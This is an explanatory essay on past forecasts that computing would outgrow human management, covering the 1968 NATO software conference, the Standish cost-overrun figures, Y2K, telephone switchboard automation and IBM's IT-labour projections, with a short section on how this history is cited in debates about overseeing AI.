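# Past forecasts that computing would become too complex for humans to manage

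## What did it mean to say that computing would become unmanageable?

Since the 1960s, programmers, computer companies and academics have forecast that computer systems would become too complex for people to manage. Some were concerned with writing large programs, others with the staff needed to keep machines running, the patience of ordinary users, or the internet as a whole. Computing has grown enormously since the earliest of these forecasts and people still run it, so people now cite the forecasts in arguments about artificial intelligence. But it is hard to say whether the forecasters were wrong, because they did not all mean the same thing by "unmanageable" and several of them were trying to get people to act.

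### Building, running, using and overseeing

When a hospital puts all its applications on one computer, the whole system becomes very sensitive to weaknesses in its software, according to d'Agapeyeff, a participant in a 1968 conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. Naur and Randell (1969) quote the remark in *Software Engineering*, their report of the conference.

Managing such a system takes four kinds of work. Programmers have to build it, which means deciding what it must do, dividing it into parts, writing the parts and testing them together. Operators have to run it. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes that job as installing, configuring, optimising, maintaining and merging systems. It mentions databases with hundreds of settings that few people know how to tune, and failures that take a team of programmers several weeks to diagnose. Nurses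 and clerks have to use the system, mostly with no idea how it works. Somebody, perhaps a manager, auditor or regulator, has to oversee it by knowing what it is doing, judging whether that is acceptable, and correcting or stopping it if not.

People can manage one of these tasks while failing at another. A nurse may find a system easy to use even though its operators can barely keep it running, and a system that never breaks down may be printing wrong doses that nobody checks. Anyone who forecasts that computing will become unmanageable should say which task will fail.

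### Complexity, and the means of handling it

Complexity here means the number of parts in a system and the number of ways they affect one another. The more complex a system is, the more a person must understand to predict what it will do. Most of the difficulty comes from the interactions. If any of a system's n parts can affect any other, each part has n − 1 possible partners. Multiplying by n counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Ten parts have 45 pairs and a hundred parts have 4,950, so a tenfold increase in parts produces 110 times as many pairs.

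Programmers know the formula from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), which applied it to coordinating the parts of a programming task. Three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much. Brooks added that the burden is greater still when three or four people must settle something jointly. Ten parts have 120 possible groups of three, and a hundred have 161,700. Real systems fall well short of these maximums because most parts of a well-made program never interact with most of the others, and much of software engineering consists of keeping those interactions few.

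The usual way to keep a complex system manageable is an abstraction layer, a part of the system that people can use if they know what it does, even if they don't know how it does it. For example, a programmer can save a file without knowing where on the disk the operating system puts the data. A part's interface is the set of stated rules by which a person or another part of the system uses it. At the 1968 conference, a speaker named Harr described the steps in programming an electronic telephone exchange. The team had to define the interfaces between blocks of the program precisely as soon as it had divided the program up, before anyone wrote the blocks in detail.

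A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to check the system against it. Another participant, Selig, distinguished the external specification, which covers what the user can control and see, from the internal design, which covers the program structures that implement it. He also insisted that each had to inform the other throughout a project. The people building a layer therefore have to consider both, even though its users can ignore the internal design.

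Two more terms cover help from outside the system. Tooling means programs that help people build, test, run or monitor other programs. An early and important example is the compiler, which translates human-readable code into machine instructions. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that coordinates people, such as a standards group, an incident-response centre or a regulator.

When these things work, the result is absorption, in which a system grows more complex while each unit of it takes less human effort to manage. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2001), a manifesto about the complexity of corporate computing, gives an example from the telephone network. In the 1920s AT&T's Bell System introduced automatic switching, which let the network keep growing without needing more switchboard operators than the company could find. The complexity moved from the switchboard into the exchange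 equipment, where engineers had to deal with it. IBM acknowledged that its own proposals would likewise require more complex underlying systems to make things simpler for administrators and users.

### Four kinds of forecast

The warnings differ in what their authors expected to give way.

- Comprehension: people will not understand the system. Kolence told the 1968 conference that certain large systems were making demands beyond the field's capabilities, and Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, tied the growing obscurity of large systems to the need to take them on trust.
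- Labour: there will be too few skilled people. IBM warned in 2001 that, at the rate computing was expanding, the world would run short of workers able to keep its systems going.
- Usability: ordinary users will give up. Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in the design of websites, warned in 1999 that most people would try the web and abandon it unless the great majority of sites improved.
- Collapse: the system will fail under its own load. Robert Metcalfe, the engineer who developed the Ethernet networking technology, predicted in a magazine column that the internet would collapse during 1996; Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, dates the prediction to 4 December 1995.

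One document can contain more than one of these forecasts. IBM followed its labour forecast with one about comprehension. It said that even with enough skilled people, systems would soon require decisions faster than any human could make them and present problems with too many variables for any human to solve. Kephart and Chess, who worked at IBM, repeated the point two years later, writing that systems would soon be too complex for even the most skilled integrators to manage.

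The difference matters because training, higher pay or better tooling can relieve a shortage of staff, but hiring does little for a system that nobody can grasp. By Brooks's reasoning, hiring may do harm, since each new worker must coordinate with all the others. IBM had a commercial interest in the remedy it proposed, computing systems that manage themselves, because it hoped to supply them.

The forecasts also differ in how much of computing they cover. Kolence said there was no crisis in sorting routines or payroll programs, and Buxton, another participant, said that 99 percent of computers worked "tolerably satisfactorily." A listener could accept Kolence's warning and still expect nearly all computing to go well.

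### True, failed and averted forecasts

A forecast comes true if the predicted event happens to the systems the forecaster had in mind by the date the forecaster gave. Few of the warnings are that exact. In *Was Bob a year too early?*, Bradner (1997) raised this objection to Metcalfe's forecast of an internet collapse. He argued that the internet is a collection of separate providers' networks, any of which may have serious problems, and that it is hard to picture the whole internet collapsing. Unless a forecaster says how much must stop working and for how long, people can take one bad day as proof that the forecast was right, or one good year as proof that it was wrong.

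Forecasts that people would stop understanding their systems have a different weakness, because they can come true without anyone noticing. If people respond to systems they cannot understand by trusting them, as Rosenberg's argument implies, a hospital keeps working though nobody understands all of its software, and no disaster shows when that understanding was lost. A better test is whether anyone can find the cause of a fault soon enough for the answer to be useful.

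If the predicted event clearly does not happen, either the forecast failed because the forecaster was wrong about the danger, or the danger was real and people averted the event by acting. The outcome is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking whether the event would have happened if everyone had carried on as before.

The best-known dispute of this sort concerns the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, and programmers saved it by storing years as two digits. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a program asked in 2000 for the age of someone born in 1950, which would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Some systems would keep running, some would fill their databases with false figures, and some would stop, and it was almost impossible to predict which would do what. The flaw was simple, but it was dangerous because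 it had spread through so many connected systems. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, published a warning about two-digit years in 1971, but the concern caught on only a few years before the deadline, when governments and companies began a huge repair effort.

Little of importance broke on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, is subtitled "Crisis Averted". The economist John Quiggin is less sure. In *Y2K*, he recalls having correctly predicted that there would be few critical problems anywhere, and points out that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how grave the problem was or on the costs and benefits of the alternative responses. Sceptics also point out that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little to prepare and came through too. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The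 Conversation, replies that software patches went out worldwide, so the work of those who prepared protected those who did not.

That reply accounts for organisations that used standard software, but less well for any that ran programs written in-house, for which no supplier would have issued a patch. A careful study of organisations that ran such programs and did nothing would have been the most informative. The premise that little went wrong is also open to question. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because people were too embarrassed to talk about it, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The bug was real and the repairs removed much of it, but we don't know how large a disaster they averted.

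Y2K also prompted a forecast that skilled programmers would run short. In 1996, estimates for repairing business software on mainframes ran at $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the shortage to push the price above $4 by 1998. The essay *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* relays that automated repair tools instead became so accurate that the price fell to a few pennies a line, and organisations that had started late were able to catch up.

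IBM's forecast is also hard to classify, as are the larger labour forecasts, for the same reason. IBM said that things would get worse "without new approaches", so if new approaches arrive, the forecast has not strictly failed. But companies want cheaper administration whether or not anyone has issued a warning, and a forecaster who assumes that tools will not improve has overlooked the example of the telephone network. It seems fairest to call a forecast averted only where people acted because of the danger, and to count ordinary technical progress against the forecaster.

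### Why the record comes up in debates about AI

Some people draw confidence from this history. Grady Booch, who helped create a standard notation for designing software, recalled in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026) that developers feared for their jobs when compilers appeared, and that the profession adapted. He regards AI coding tools as a similar rise in abstraction. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the argument from writing software to overseeing AI. It lists methods that have worked on traditional software and says they are "equally applicable to AI". They include limiting each program's access to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification.

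Others say that the comparison fails, usually starting with compilers. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security company Trail of Bits, argues that a compiler is guaranteed to preserve a program's meaning while changing its form, and that if it fails to do so, it has a bug that someone can fix. A language model comes with no such guarantee and may produce different code when given the same request twice. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on a networking blog, adds that compilers have had decades of bug fixes and that no amount of looping by AI agents will close the gap.

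To illustrate its argument about guarantees, Trail of Bits had three leading models translate a one-line function, which adds 1 to a whole number, from C into Python. All three gave the same answer, and none pointed out that C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large for its allotted space, whereas Python produces a larger number. The example is weaker than the argument, since the two functions agree wherever C defines a result, but the argument doesn't depend on it. But Trail of Bits also recommends formal verification, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, so part of the disagreement is about whether the guarantee can be added afterwards.

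Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe, raise an objection that verifying code would not answer. In the *Resources for Chapter 2* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted", and say it violates many assumptions people normally make about human inventions. Developers train such a system with an automatic procedure instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. If that is right, only half of Selig's distinction applies. A developer can still write an external specification for the system, but nobody designed the internal structure that is supposed to satisfy it.

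## Was there a software crisis in 1968, and did it end?

Historians usually begin accounts of the software crisis with the NATO conference held in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. More than fifty people from eleven countries attended. The crisis, as people later described it, was that large software was growing beyond anyone's ability to build it reliably. According to Naur and Randell, the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that software needed the kind of theory and discipline that other branches of engineering already had.

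### What people said at Garmisch

The participants repeatedly discussed OS/360, the operating system that managed memory, devices and other programs on IBM's System/360 computers. David, a manager at Bell Labs, cited the head of IBM as saying that it had cost over $50 million a year during its preparation and taken at least 5,000 man-years of work. Nash, who worked for IBM, said an early version released in 1966 had 1,043 modules and almost 400,000 statements. That many modules can form about 543,000 pairs, and although most pairs presumably never interacted, somebody had to check that they didn't.

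D'Agapeyeff, who ran a software company, said that a European computer manufacturer often had fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 and probably had 1,000 to 2,000 by 1968. He asked how many it would need in 1978 but did not give an estimate. If the number had grown at least twentyfold again, a single company would have had 20,000 or more programmers.

Opler, of IBM, expected errors to grow exponentially as systems got larger. When he asked how many errors people should accept in a system of a million instructions, the computer scientist Alan Perlis answered "Seven" and got a laugh. Opler may well have been right about the growth, but it would not necessarily mean that code was getting worse. If programs grow exponentially and programmers keep making the same number of mistakes per thousand lines, the total number of errors grows exponentially too. Someone who depends on the whole system will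 still run into more of them.

David's remarks about estimates are more useful because they separate familiar work from new work. When a team had done something similar before, its estimates were often right to within 10 to 30 percent. When the task involved new concepts, they were likely to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4. Harr's telephone exchange shows how much productivity could vary even within one project. The programs that operated and maintained the exchange were produced at rates of 515 and 630 words of code per man-year, while two supporting tools, a compiler and a data assembler, were produced at over 2,200. The tools had teams of 9 and 13 programmers, against 83 and 60 for the exchange programs. That fits Brooks's point about the effort coordination takes, although the exchange programs were probably also harder to write.

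Hastings, who worked with some fourteen large installations running OS/360, objected to the pessimism. He said that people there were doing what they needed to do, at a much lower cost than ever before, and seemed reasonably satisfied. Buxton said it was obvious that nearly all computers worked well enough, but he was concerned about the "sensitive edge" of computing, where failures mattered most to society. Ross, another participant, answered such reassurances by saying that a man having a heart attack is in a crisis however well his arms, legs and brain are working. Unlike a heart attack, which stops the rest of the body, a late operating system did not stop the payroll programs that were already running.

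Several speakers blamed ambition. Kinslow, who had researched time-sharing at IBM, complained about TSS/360, a system that let many people use one machine at once. IBM had committed itself to delivering it within eighteen months, on hardware that was not yet fully operational. He said he had never known bridge-builders to attempt a record span in untried materials for a new type of traffic. At least part of the gap between hopes and results came from manufacturers' sales promises. McClure gave the example of SDS, which delivered its Sigma 7 with a substantially better operating system than the limited one that IBM 7090 users had managed with for years. There were still "howls of anguish", because SDS had promised far more.

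### Who was in the room

Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, argues that historians have misunderstood the Garmisch meeting, and traces it to a quarrel over Algol, an international project to design a programming language. Algol 60 had been very influential, but the committee responsible for its successor chose a design that several of its best-known members disliked. Peter Naur and Niklaus Wirth resigned from the committee shortly after a meeting in May 1968. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, drafted a minority report calling the new language obsolete as a programming tool. The chairman at Garmisch, Friedrich Bauer, was one of Algol's founders, and both editors of the conference report belonged to the dissenting group. By Haigh's count, 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to Algol or designed languages inspired by it.

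Haigh counts 24 participants from universities, 10 from corporate research laboratories, 10 from other parts of computer manufacturers and 5 from software and service companies. Banks, insurers and manufacturing firms, which employed many of the world's programmers, sent nobody, and no managers of corporate application programming attended. Brooks and the other leading figures behind OS/360 were also absent, although participants discussed OS/360 more than any other program. Haigh adds that "software" at that time usually meant operating systems and compilers. Payroll and accounting programs, which companies mostly wrote for themselves, were hardly on the agenda. He identifies only one member of IBM's delegation, Hastings, whose users were satisfied, as coming from a mainstream group rather than a research centre.

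The phrase "software crisis" appears once in the 1968 report, in an aside by the editors. Haigh credits its spread to Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture. Complaints about late and disappointing software went back to the 1950s, and in 1961 a trade magazine had announced a crisis in punched-card accounting. Albert Endres, who attended the Garmisch conference for IBM, later said that theorists had exaggerated the software crisis to justify their work.

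Other historians, whose accounts Haigh (2010) reviews in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, give the crisis a wider reach. Michael Mahoney, whose 1988 paper brought the crisis into the scholarly literature, thought it pervaded the industry. Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray treated the Garmisch conference as the point at which programming began to turn from a craft into an engineering discipline. Nathan Ensmenger extended the crisis to programming of all kinds and linked it to corporate managers' efforts to control their programmers. Donald MacKenzie is closest to Haigh, since he connects the conference with the movement to prove programs correct, but he describes the guest list as a careful selection from universities, industry and important users.

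Haigh's strong evidence about attendance rules out any claim that the conference represented ordinary data processing, but it does less to show that the trouble was imaginary. The figure for OS/360's cost came from the head of IBM, who had no reason to exaggerate it. Participants also discussed hospital systems, telephone exchanges and air traffic control, which mattered to many people besides compiler writers. And Dijkstra noted just after the meeting that he had never seen 24 of the 55 attendees before, so the participants did not all know each other already.

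Participants at the 1968 conference agreed much more readily that there was a problem than on what to do about it. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell (2018) remembers the follow-up conference in Rome in 1969 as ill-tempered, with a gulf between researchers and practitioners. The organisers hoped to persuade NATO to fund an international software engineering institute, but the plan failed because the participants were sceptical. Tom Simpson of IBM wrote a satire about "masterpiece engineering", in which a promising student called L. da Vinci becomes a project manager and has to procure paints, canvases and brushes for everyone else.

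### Dijkstra's explanation and his forecast

In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra blamed the crisis mainly on the power of the new machines. Early programmers had struggled to fit their work into slow computers with tiny memories, and many people expected programming to stop being a problem once the machines improved. But as the machines became more than a thousand times as powerful, he said, society's ambition to use them grew in proportion, and programmers had to meet it. He also mentioned features that made the newer machines harder to handle, such as interruptions from other devices at unpredictable moments, but considered them a minor cause.

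This agrees with what Kinslow and David had said at Garmisch, and it seems to be the best short explanation anyone has offered. But if ambition always rises with ability, every generation will attempt some projects beyond the state of the art. A crisis of that kind could never end, and it would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary difficulty of doing something for the first time.

Dijkstra nevertheless thought that, well before the end of the 1970s, people might need only a few percent of the labour to build the systems that were then straining their abilities, and that the results might be "virtually free of bugs". He set three conditions for this.

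1. People had to recognise the need for change, which he thought they had done since Garmisch.
2. The economic need had to be strong enough. The software for a system then cost roughly as much as the hardware. Manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall by a factor of ten over the next decade, and he believed that society would not accept software that stayed as expensive as before.
3. The change had to be technically feasible. He gave six arguments that it might be, most of which depended on programmers confining themselves to programs whose structure a person could grasp. Since testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none, he wanted programmers to develop a proof of correctness alongside each program.

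He called this only one of the possible futures, so it would be unfair to treat it as a promise. The part about bugs did not happen. Haigh writes that the mathematical approach Dijkstra favoured, now known as formal methods, played an increasingly marginal role in software engineering from the late 1970s. Dijkstra's forecast was about what would happen in industry, and it allowed for resistance, mainly from universities and from users attached to their old programs. This weakens the defence that industry never really tried his remedy.

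The part of Dijkstra's forecast about labour is harder to judge. He was talking about a fixed task, so the right test would be to rebuild a system that was difficult in 1972 and measure the labour it took in 1979, which few organisations would have had any reason to do. Compilers are probably his best case. Dijkstra recalled that his own group's Algol compiler had taken less than three man-years, while IBM's Fortran was rumoured to have taken 300, and Haigh says that by the 1970s standard tools had made it relatively trivial to implement a new language. Something like the forecast came true for compilers, though part of the gain came before he made it. This is weak evidence about operating systems, which were the main worry at Garmisch.

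Dijkstra's economic condition also had a gap. Cheaper hardware makes more uses of computers worthwhile, so buyers may order more software instead of insisting on cheaper software, as his own account of ambition would predict. He partly saw this problem. In the same lecture, he warned that programming would remain very difficult because programmers, once better tools had freed them from unnecessary trouble, would move on to problems that were still well beyond them.

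### The 189 percent figure

People who say the crisis continued have most often cited the Standish Group, a company that surveys software projects. Its 1994 CHAOS report classed 16 percent of projects as successes, 31 percent as outright failures and 53 percent as "challenged", meaning late, over budget or short of features. The report gave an average cost overrun of 189 percent. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) still calls the CHAOS report the most influential body of research linking software development with failure.

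Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, had trouble finding out what Standish's 189 percent figure referred to. Standish's publications described it in one place as the overrun on challenged projects, and in another as the overrun on challenged and cancelled projects together. Elsewhere they said that projects cost 189 percent of the original estimate, an overrun of only 89 percent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown, they got a figure close to 89 percent. Of the 50 web documents they looked at that cited the result, half took it to mean an overrun of 189 percent and half took it to mean 89.

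The sample is a bigger problem. Standish wrote that it had contacted a random sample of senior IT executives and asked them "to share failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected the projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. Standish also seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget.

Three peer-reviewed surveys, published in 1984, 1988 and 1992, found average overruns of 33 or 34 percent, far below Standish's 189 percent. They included successful projects, which Standish left out of its average, but these made up only 16 percent of Standish's sample, too few to explain such a large difference. The three surveys may agree less closely than they seem to, because *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists the 1984 survey's average cost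 overrun as 66.7 percent, though that is still far below Standish's figure.

Standish's later reports gave overruns of 142 percent for 1996, 69 percent for 1998, 45 percent for 2000 and 43 percent for 2002. Anyone who accepts the first figure should also accept that most of the crisis went away within about six years. Jørgensen and Moløkken find it hard to believe that overruns halved between 1996 and 1998, and suspect that Standish's samples became more representative. If so, the improvement is as doubtful as the original disaster. The first figure also did some harm by making poor results look good. One project cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report on its performance excused it as better than the industry average.

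Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object to Standish's definitions. Standish judged success entirely by how well a project matched its estimates of cost, time and features, and only counted overruns and missing features against it. A company that doubled all its estimates would look more successful without building anything better. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in those projects at all.

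This was not the first time people had treated a sample of failures as representative of the industry. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, people in the 1980s cited a study by the US government's audit office as evidence of a software crisis. A researcher later reread the study and found that the office had been open about covering only projects already known to be failing.

### Ordinary projects and extreme ones

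The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues uses much better data. They collected records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from companies and half from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. For 4,677 of them, they could compare the actual cost with the estimate. The median project cost what its owners had expected, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. Yet the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a small number went far over budget. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a minor customisation that was estimated at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

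The overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the probability density is proportional to x^−2.3, where x is the actual cost divided by the estimate. The share of these projects exceeding a given x is therefore (x/2)^−1.3, which gives about 41 percent above four times the estimate, 12 percent above ten times and 5 percent above twenty times. Projects above ten times their estimate were even more common in the data than the formula predicts. Because the exponent is between 2 and 3, the distribution has a finite average but no finite variance. A manager who calculates the usual spread from past projects can therefore be badly misled, since the next disaster may be larger than any on record.

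Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that connections between the parts of a system are the cause. A problem in one component can spread because the components that depend on it may need changes too. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a power law, though that does not prove that chain reactions produced this one. A power law is still what one would expect if interactions are the main source of complexity.

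The researchers found no significant change in the size of overruns over the thirteen years. Projects in general probably went somewhat worse than those in their data, because they had to leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part. Firms that keep good records and are willing to share them are likely to be better run than most.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports cost overruns for 23 types of project. The table shows six of these types for comparison. A value of 1.00 means that the average project was on budget.

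| Type of project | Average cost ÷ estimate | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1.15 | 10% |
| Bridges | 1.26 | 21% |
| Rail | 1.39 | 27% |
| Buildings | 1.58 | 28% |
| IT | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 55% |

Only four of the other 22 project types had a worse average overrun than IT, but 14, including bridges, had a larger share of projects more than 50 percent over budget. Kinslow's comparison with bridge-building was therefore half right, since a bridge is more likely than an IT project to go badly over budget but much less likely to cost ten times the expected amount. The sample contains 5,360 IT projects, so it probably overlaps heavily with the earlier one and can't show whether cost overruns have improved since 2014.

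The more recent evidence is thinner. Robert Charette says in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025) that he has covered hundreds of failures for the magazine since 2005, and he sees little progress. He writes, in a passage quoted in Jim Nielsen's *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects* (2025), that global IT spending has risen from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion since 2005, after inflation, while success rates have not markedly improved. That is consistent with stagnation, but if the extra money bought extra projects, people are also completing far more software. The consultancy BCG, which sells advice to companies like those it surveyed, asked managers for their impressions. Nearly half said that more than 30 percent of their organisations' technology projects ran late or over budget, and BCG found no correlation between a company's method and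 its success.

None of these figures directly measures what worried people at Garmisch. An overrun is the difference between a result and a forecast, so it can stay the same for decades while systems become vastly larger, if planners' ambitions grow as fast as their abilities. We should expect this if Dijkstra's account of ambition is right. Flat overruns are therefore good evidence that people have not learned to predict the cost of large projects, but poor evidence that they have not learned to build them.

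### Packages and one-off systems

Randell, who edited both conference reports, thinks that any fair account has to separate two industries. In 1968 almost all large software projects were one-offs, designed from scratch for a single customer. Companies barely sold packaged software, meaning programs that many customers buy ready-made, until IBM began to price its software separately from its hardware in 1969. (McIlroy had proposed an industry of standard software components at Garmisch, but complete packages are a different thing.)

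Software packages escape many of the troubles described at Garmisch. Their makers usually start with a fairly simple program, sell it rather too early, and improve it over many versions while thousands of customers act as unpaid testers. Competition removes many of the bad ones. Making another copy costs next to nothing, so a program that took thousands of man-years to write can still be cheap for each user. Randell says that the results are often far better and more sophisticated than the software that caused concern in 1968. Perlis had similarly said at the time that the best hope lay in evolving from the good but limited systems already in the field. The crisis ended for anyone whose needs a package can meet, although Randell adds that the spread of identical software over networks has exposed customers to criminal attacks that nobody at Garmisch foresaw.

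The crisis did not end for very large one-off systems. Many of these succeed, as some did in 1968, but Randell finds that others still fail in familiar ways. His main example is the National Programme for IT in England's National Health Service, which in 2005 was said to be the largest civil IT project in the world. It was far larger than d'Agapeyeff's 1968 example of a fragile system, which was for a single hospital. The programme was meant to provide patient records, prescriptions, X-ray images and appointments to over 300 hospitals, 40,000 general practitioners and 350,000 nurses, and to cover 50 million patients.

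Randell and other computer science professors wrote to a parliamentary committee in April 2006 to ask for an independent review of the project. They worried about its size, its centralised approach to specifying and buying systems, its neglect of hospitals' existing systems, and its vague but very demanding safety and privacy requirements. The project's managers agreed that a review could be valuable, but senior government officials ruled it out. The government effectively disbanded the project in 2011, when it had met very few of its goals.

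## Would the world run out of people to run its computers?

People who forecast that computing will run short of staff usually calculate the total labour required as H = N × h, where N is the number of things that people have to look after, such as telephone calls, programs or servers, and h is the labour that each one takes. They extend the recent growth of N into the future, hold h constant, and compare H with the number of workers likely to be available. A tenfold increase in N raises H tenfold if h stays the same, but leaves H unchanged if h falls by nine tenths over the same period.

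N is usually easier to forecast than h, because sales figures show how fast it is growing. The value of h depends on inventions and on whether managers use them. A labour forecast is therefore mostly a forecast of h, though forecasters seldom present it as one.

### The switchboard story

On the telephone network, IBM's 2001 manifesto has only a chart, credited to AT&T, of the operators needed with and without automatic switching. People often tell IBM's story in a stronger form, in which half the population would have had to become switchboard operators, but that claim isn't in the manifesto.

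The earliest telling seems to be in the management writer Peter Drucker's 1985 book *Innovation and Entrepreneurship*. In a passage quoted on a Japanese web page, *2 労働力ニーズ*, Drucker wrote that a Bell System statistician made a projection in "1909 or thereabouts". The statistician compared the growth of the American population with the growth in the number of operators, and found that by 1925 or 1930 every woman between 17 and 60 would have to work at a switchboard. Drucker did not name the statistician, and no original of the projection has been found.

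There are reasons to doubt the details. Drucker wrote that Bell had an automatic switchboard in service two years later, but the Bell companies opened their first fully automated office in December 1921, according to Econ Focus' *Goodbye, operator* (2019). IBM's chart also stops at 1.2 million operators, even for the curve without automatic switching, while the United States had more than 30 million women of the relevant ages in 1930. Somebody at Bell may well have made a worrying projection, but later accounts have probably exaggerated it.

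The underlying problem was real, and in one respect worse than the formula implies, because h rises with N in a manual exchange. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) explains that each new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so operators had more switchboard positions to learn and calls had to pass through more hands. It concludes from AT&T's archives and statistical evidence that this complexity, rather than labour market conditions, led the company to automate. Econ Focus gives more weight to the steep rise in operators' wages after the First World War, but neither account depends on the country running out of women to work as operators.

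An independent company opened an automatic telephone exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but AT&T was in no hurry to follow because its Bell System managers preferred human operators, who could take messages and summon the police. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic switching for large cities, where they expected it to replace up to 70 to 80 percent of operators. Their estimate was about right, since Feigenbaum and Gross find that when a smaller city switched to dialling, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

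Nationally, however, the number of operators kept rising, from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in 1950, because N grew faster than h fell. Another million or so worked private switchboards in hotels, offices and factories, according to Conversable Economist's *telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020). Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. AT&T finished automating its network in 1978, when Santa Catalina Island off California got dial service, as Feigenbaum and Gross recount. By 1984 there were 40,000 operators, and by about 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460.

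Forecasters could also underestimate what machines would do. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline in telephone operators' jobs might be nearly over, because she thought no machine in the foreseeable future would handle credit card calls, conference calls and directory enquiries. Econ Focus notes that Bell installed its first permanent electronic switching system the following year.

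Some of the fall in h came from moving work from operators to customers, so in that limited sense nearly everyone did become a telephone operator. Automatic switching required customers to dial numbers themselves, which was one reason Bell's managers had objected to it.

### Too few programmers

In the 1970s and 1980s, similar forecasts concerned programmers. Barry Boehm, who studied the cost of software at the engineering company TRW, warned that demand for software was growing faster than the industry's ability to supply it. As a remedy, James Martin, a consultant who had worked at IBM, proposed in his book *Application Development Without Programmers* that office workers and analysts produce their own applications with simpler tools.

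In this version of the argument, h can fall, but not fast enough. Suppose demand for software grows by a fraction g each year, the number of programmers by s, and the output of each programmer by p. A gap opens when 1 + g exceeds (1 + s)(1 + p). If demand grew by 12 percent a year and the other two by 4 percent each, demand would be about 42 percent above supply after ten years.

The gap closed for several reasons. Many more people became programmers. Companies bought software packages that thousands of others used, so one team's work served many customers. Martin was also partly right, because spreadsheets let accountants do much of what they would once have asked a programmer to do. Automated tools later relieved the expected shortage of Y2K programmers in a similar way.

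A shortage of programmers can last for years without causing an obvious crisis. Existing computers keep running, wages rise, and companies delay or abandon software they wanted. Nobody has counted the programs that were wanted but never written, so it is too strong to say that the predicted shortage never came.

### One IT worker for every five users

IBM, citing only "some estimates", forecast that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses online could take over 200 million IT workers, or about one for every five users. eWeek's *Making a Computer Take Care of Itself* (2001) reported that Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, expected this within ten years.

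The figure of 200 million IT workers by 2011 is hard to reconcile with the same document's projection that demand for skilled IT workers would slightly more than double in six years. Demand that doubles in six years grows about 3.2 times in ten. At that rate, the world would have had to need around 63 million IT workers in 2001 to need 200 million by 2011.

Official statistics suggest that the ratio was wrong from the start. In 2001 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million people in computer and mathematical occupations, and roughly 140 million Americans were online, or one worker for every 50 users. By 2011 there were about 3.4 million such workers and more than 200 million users, or one for about every 60. Only about 350,000 of those workers were network and computer systems administrators, and that number is much the same today. The world had more than two billion internet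 users by 2011, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and now has about six billion.

These counts leave out foreign contractors and people who look after computers under other job titles. But for Horn's ratio to hold, the United States would have needed over 40 million IT workers in 2011, and the counts would have to have missed more than nine tenths of them.

The nearly constant ratio of workers to users also hides a large fall in h, because someone online in 2011 relied on far more computing than someone online in 2001. Servers are a better choice of N than users. *The Cost of a Cloud* (2009), by Albert Greenberg and colleagues at Microsoft, gave a typical ratio of one IT worker per 100 servers in an ordinary company and one per 1,000 in the large data centres that run cloud services.

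IBM's staff also argued from costs. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi repeated a common estimate that companies spent $9 managing storage for every $1 they spent buying it. They also said that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages, and blamed the errors on complex systems rather than poor training. Enterprise Management Associates' *Practical Autonomic Computing* (2006) cites an IBM-commissioned study in which labour made up about 70 percent of IT budgets. These cost figures show that labour was expensive, but not that each machine needed more of it. If the price of a disk halves and the administrator's work stays the same, a ratio of $9 to $1 becomes $18 to $1.

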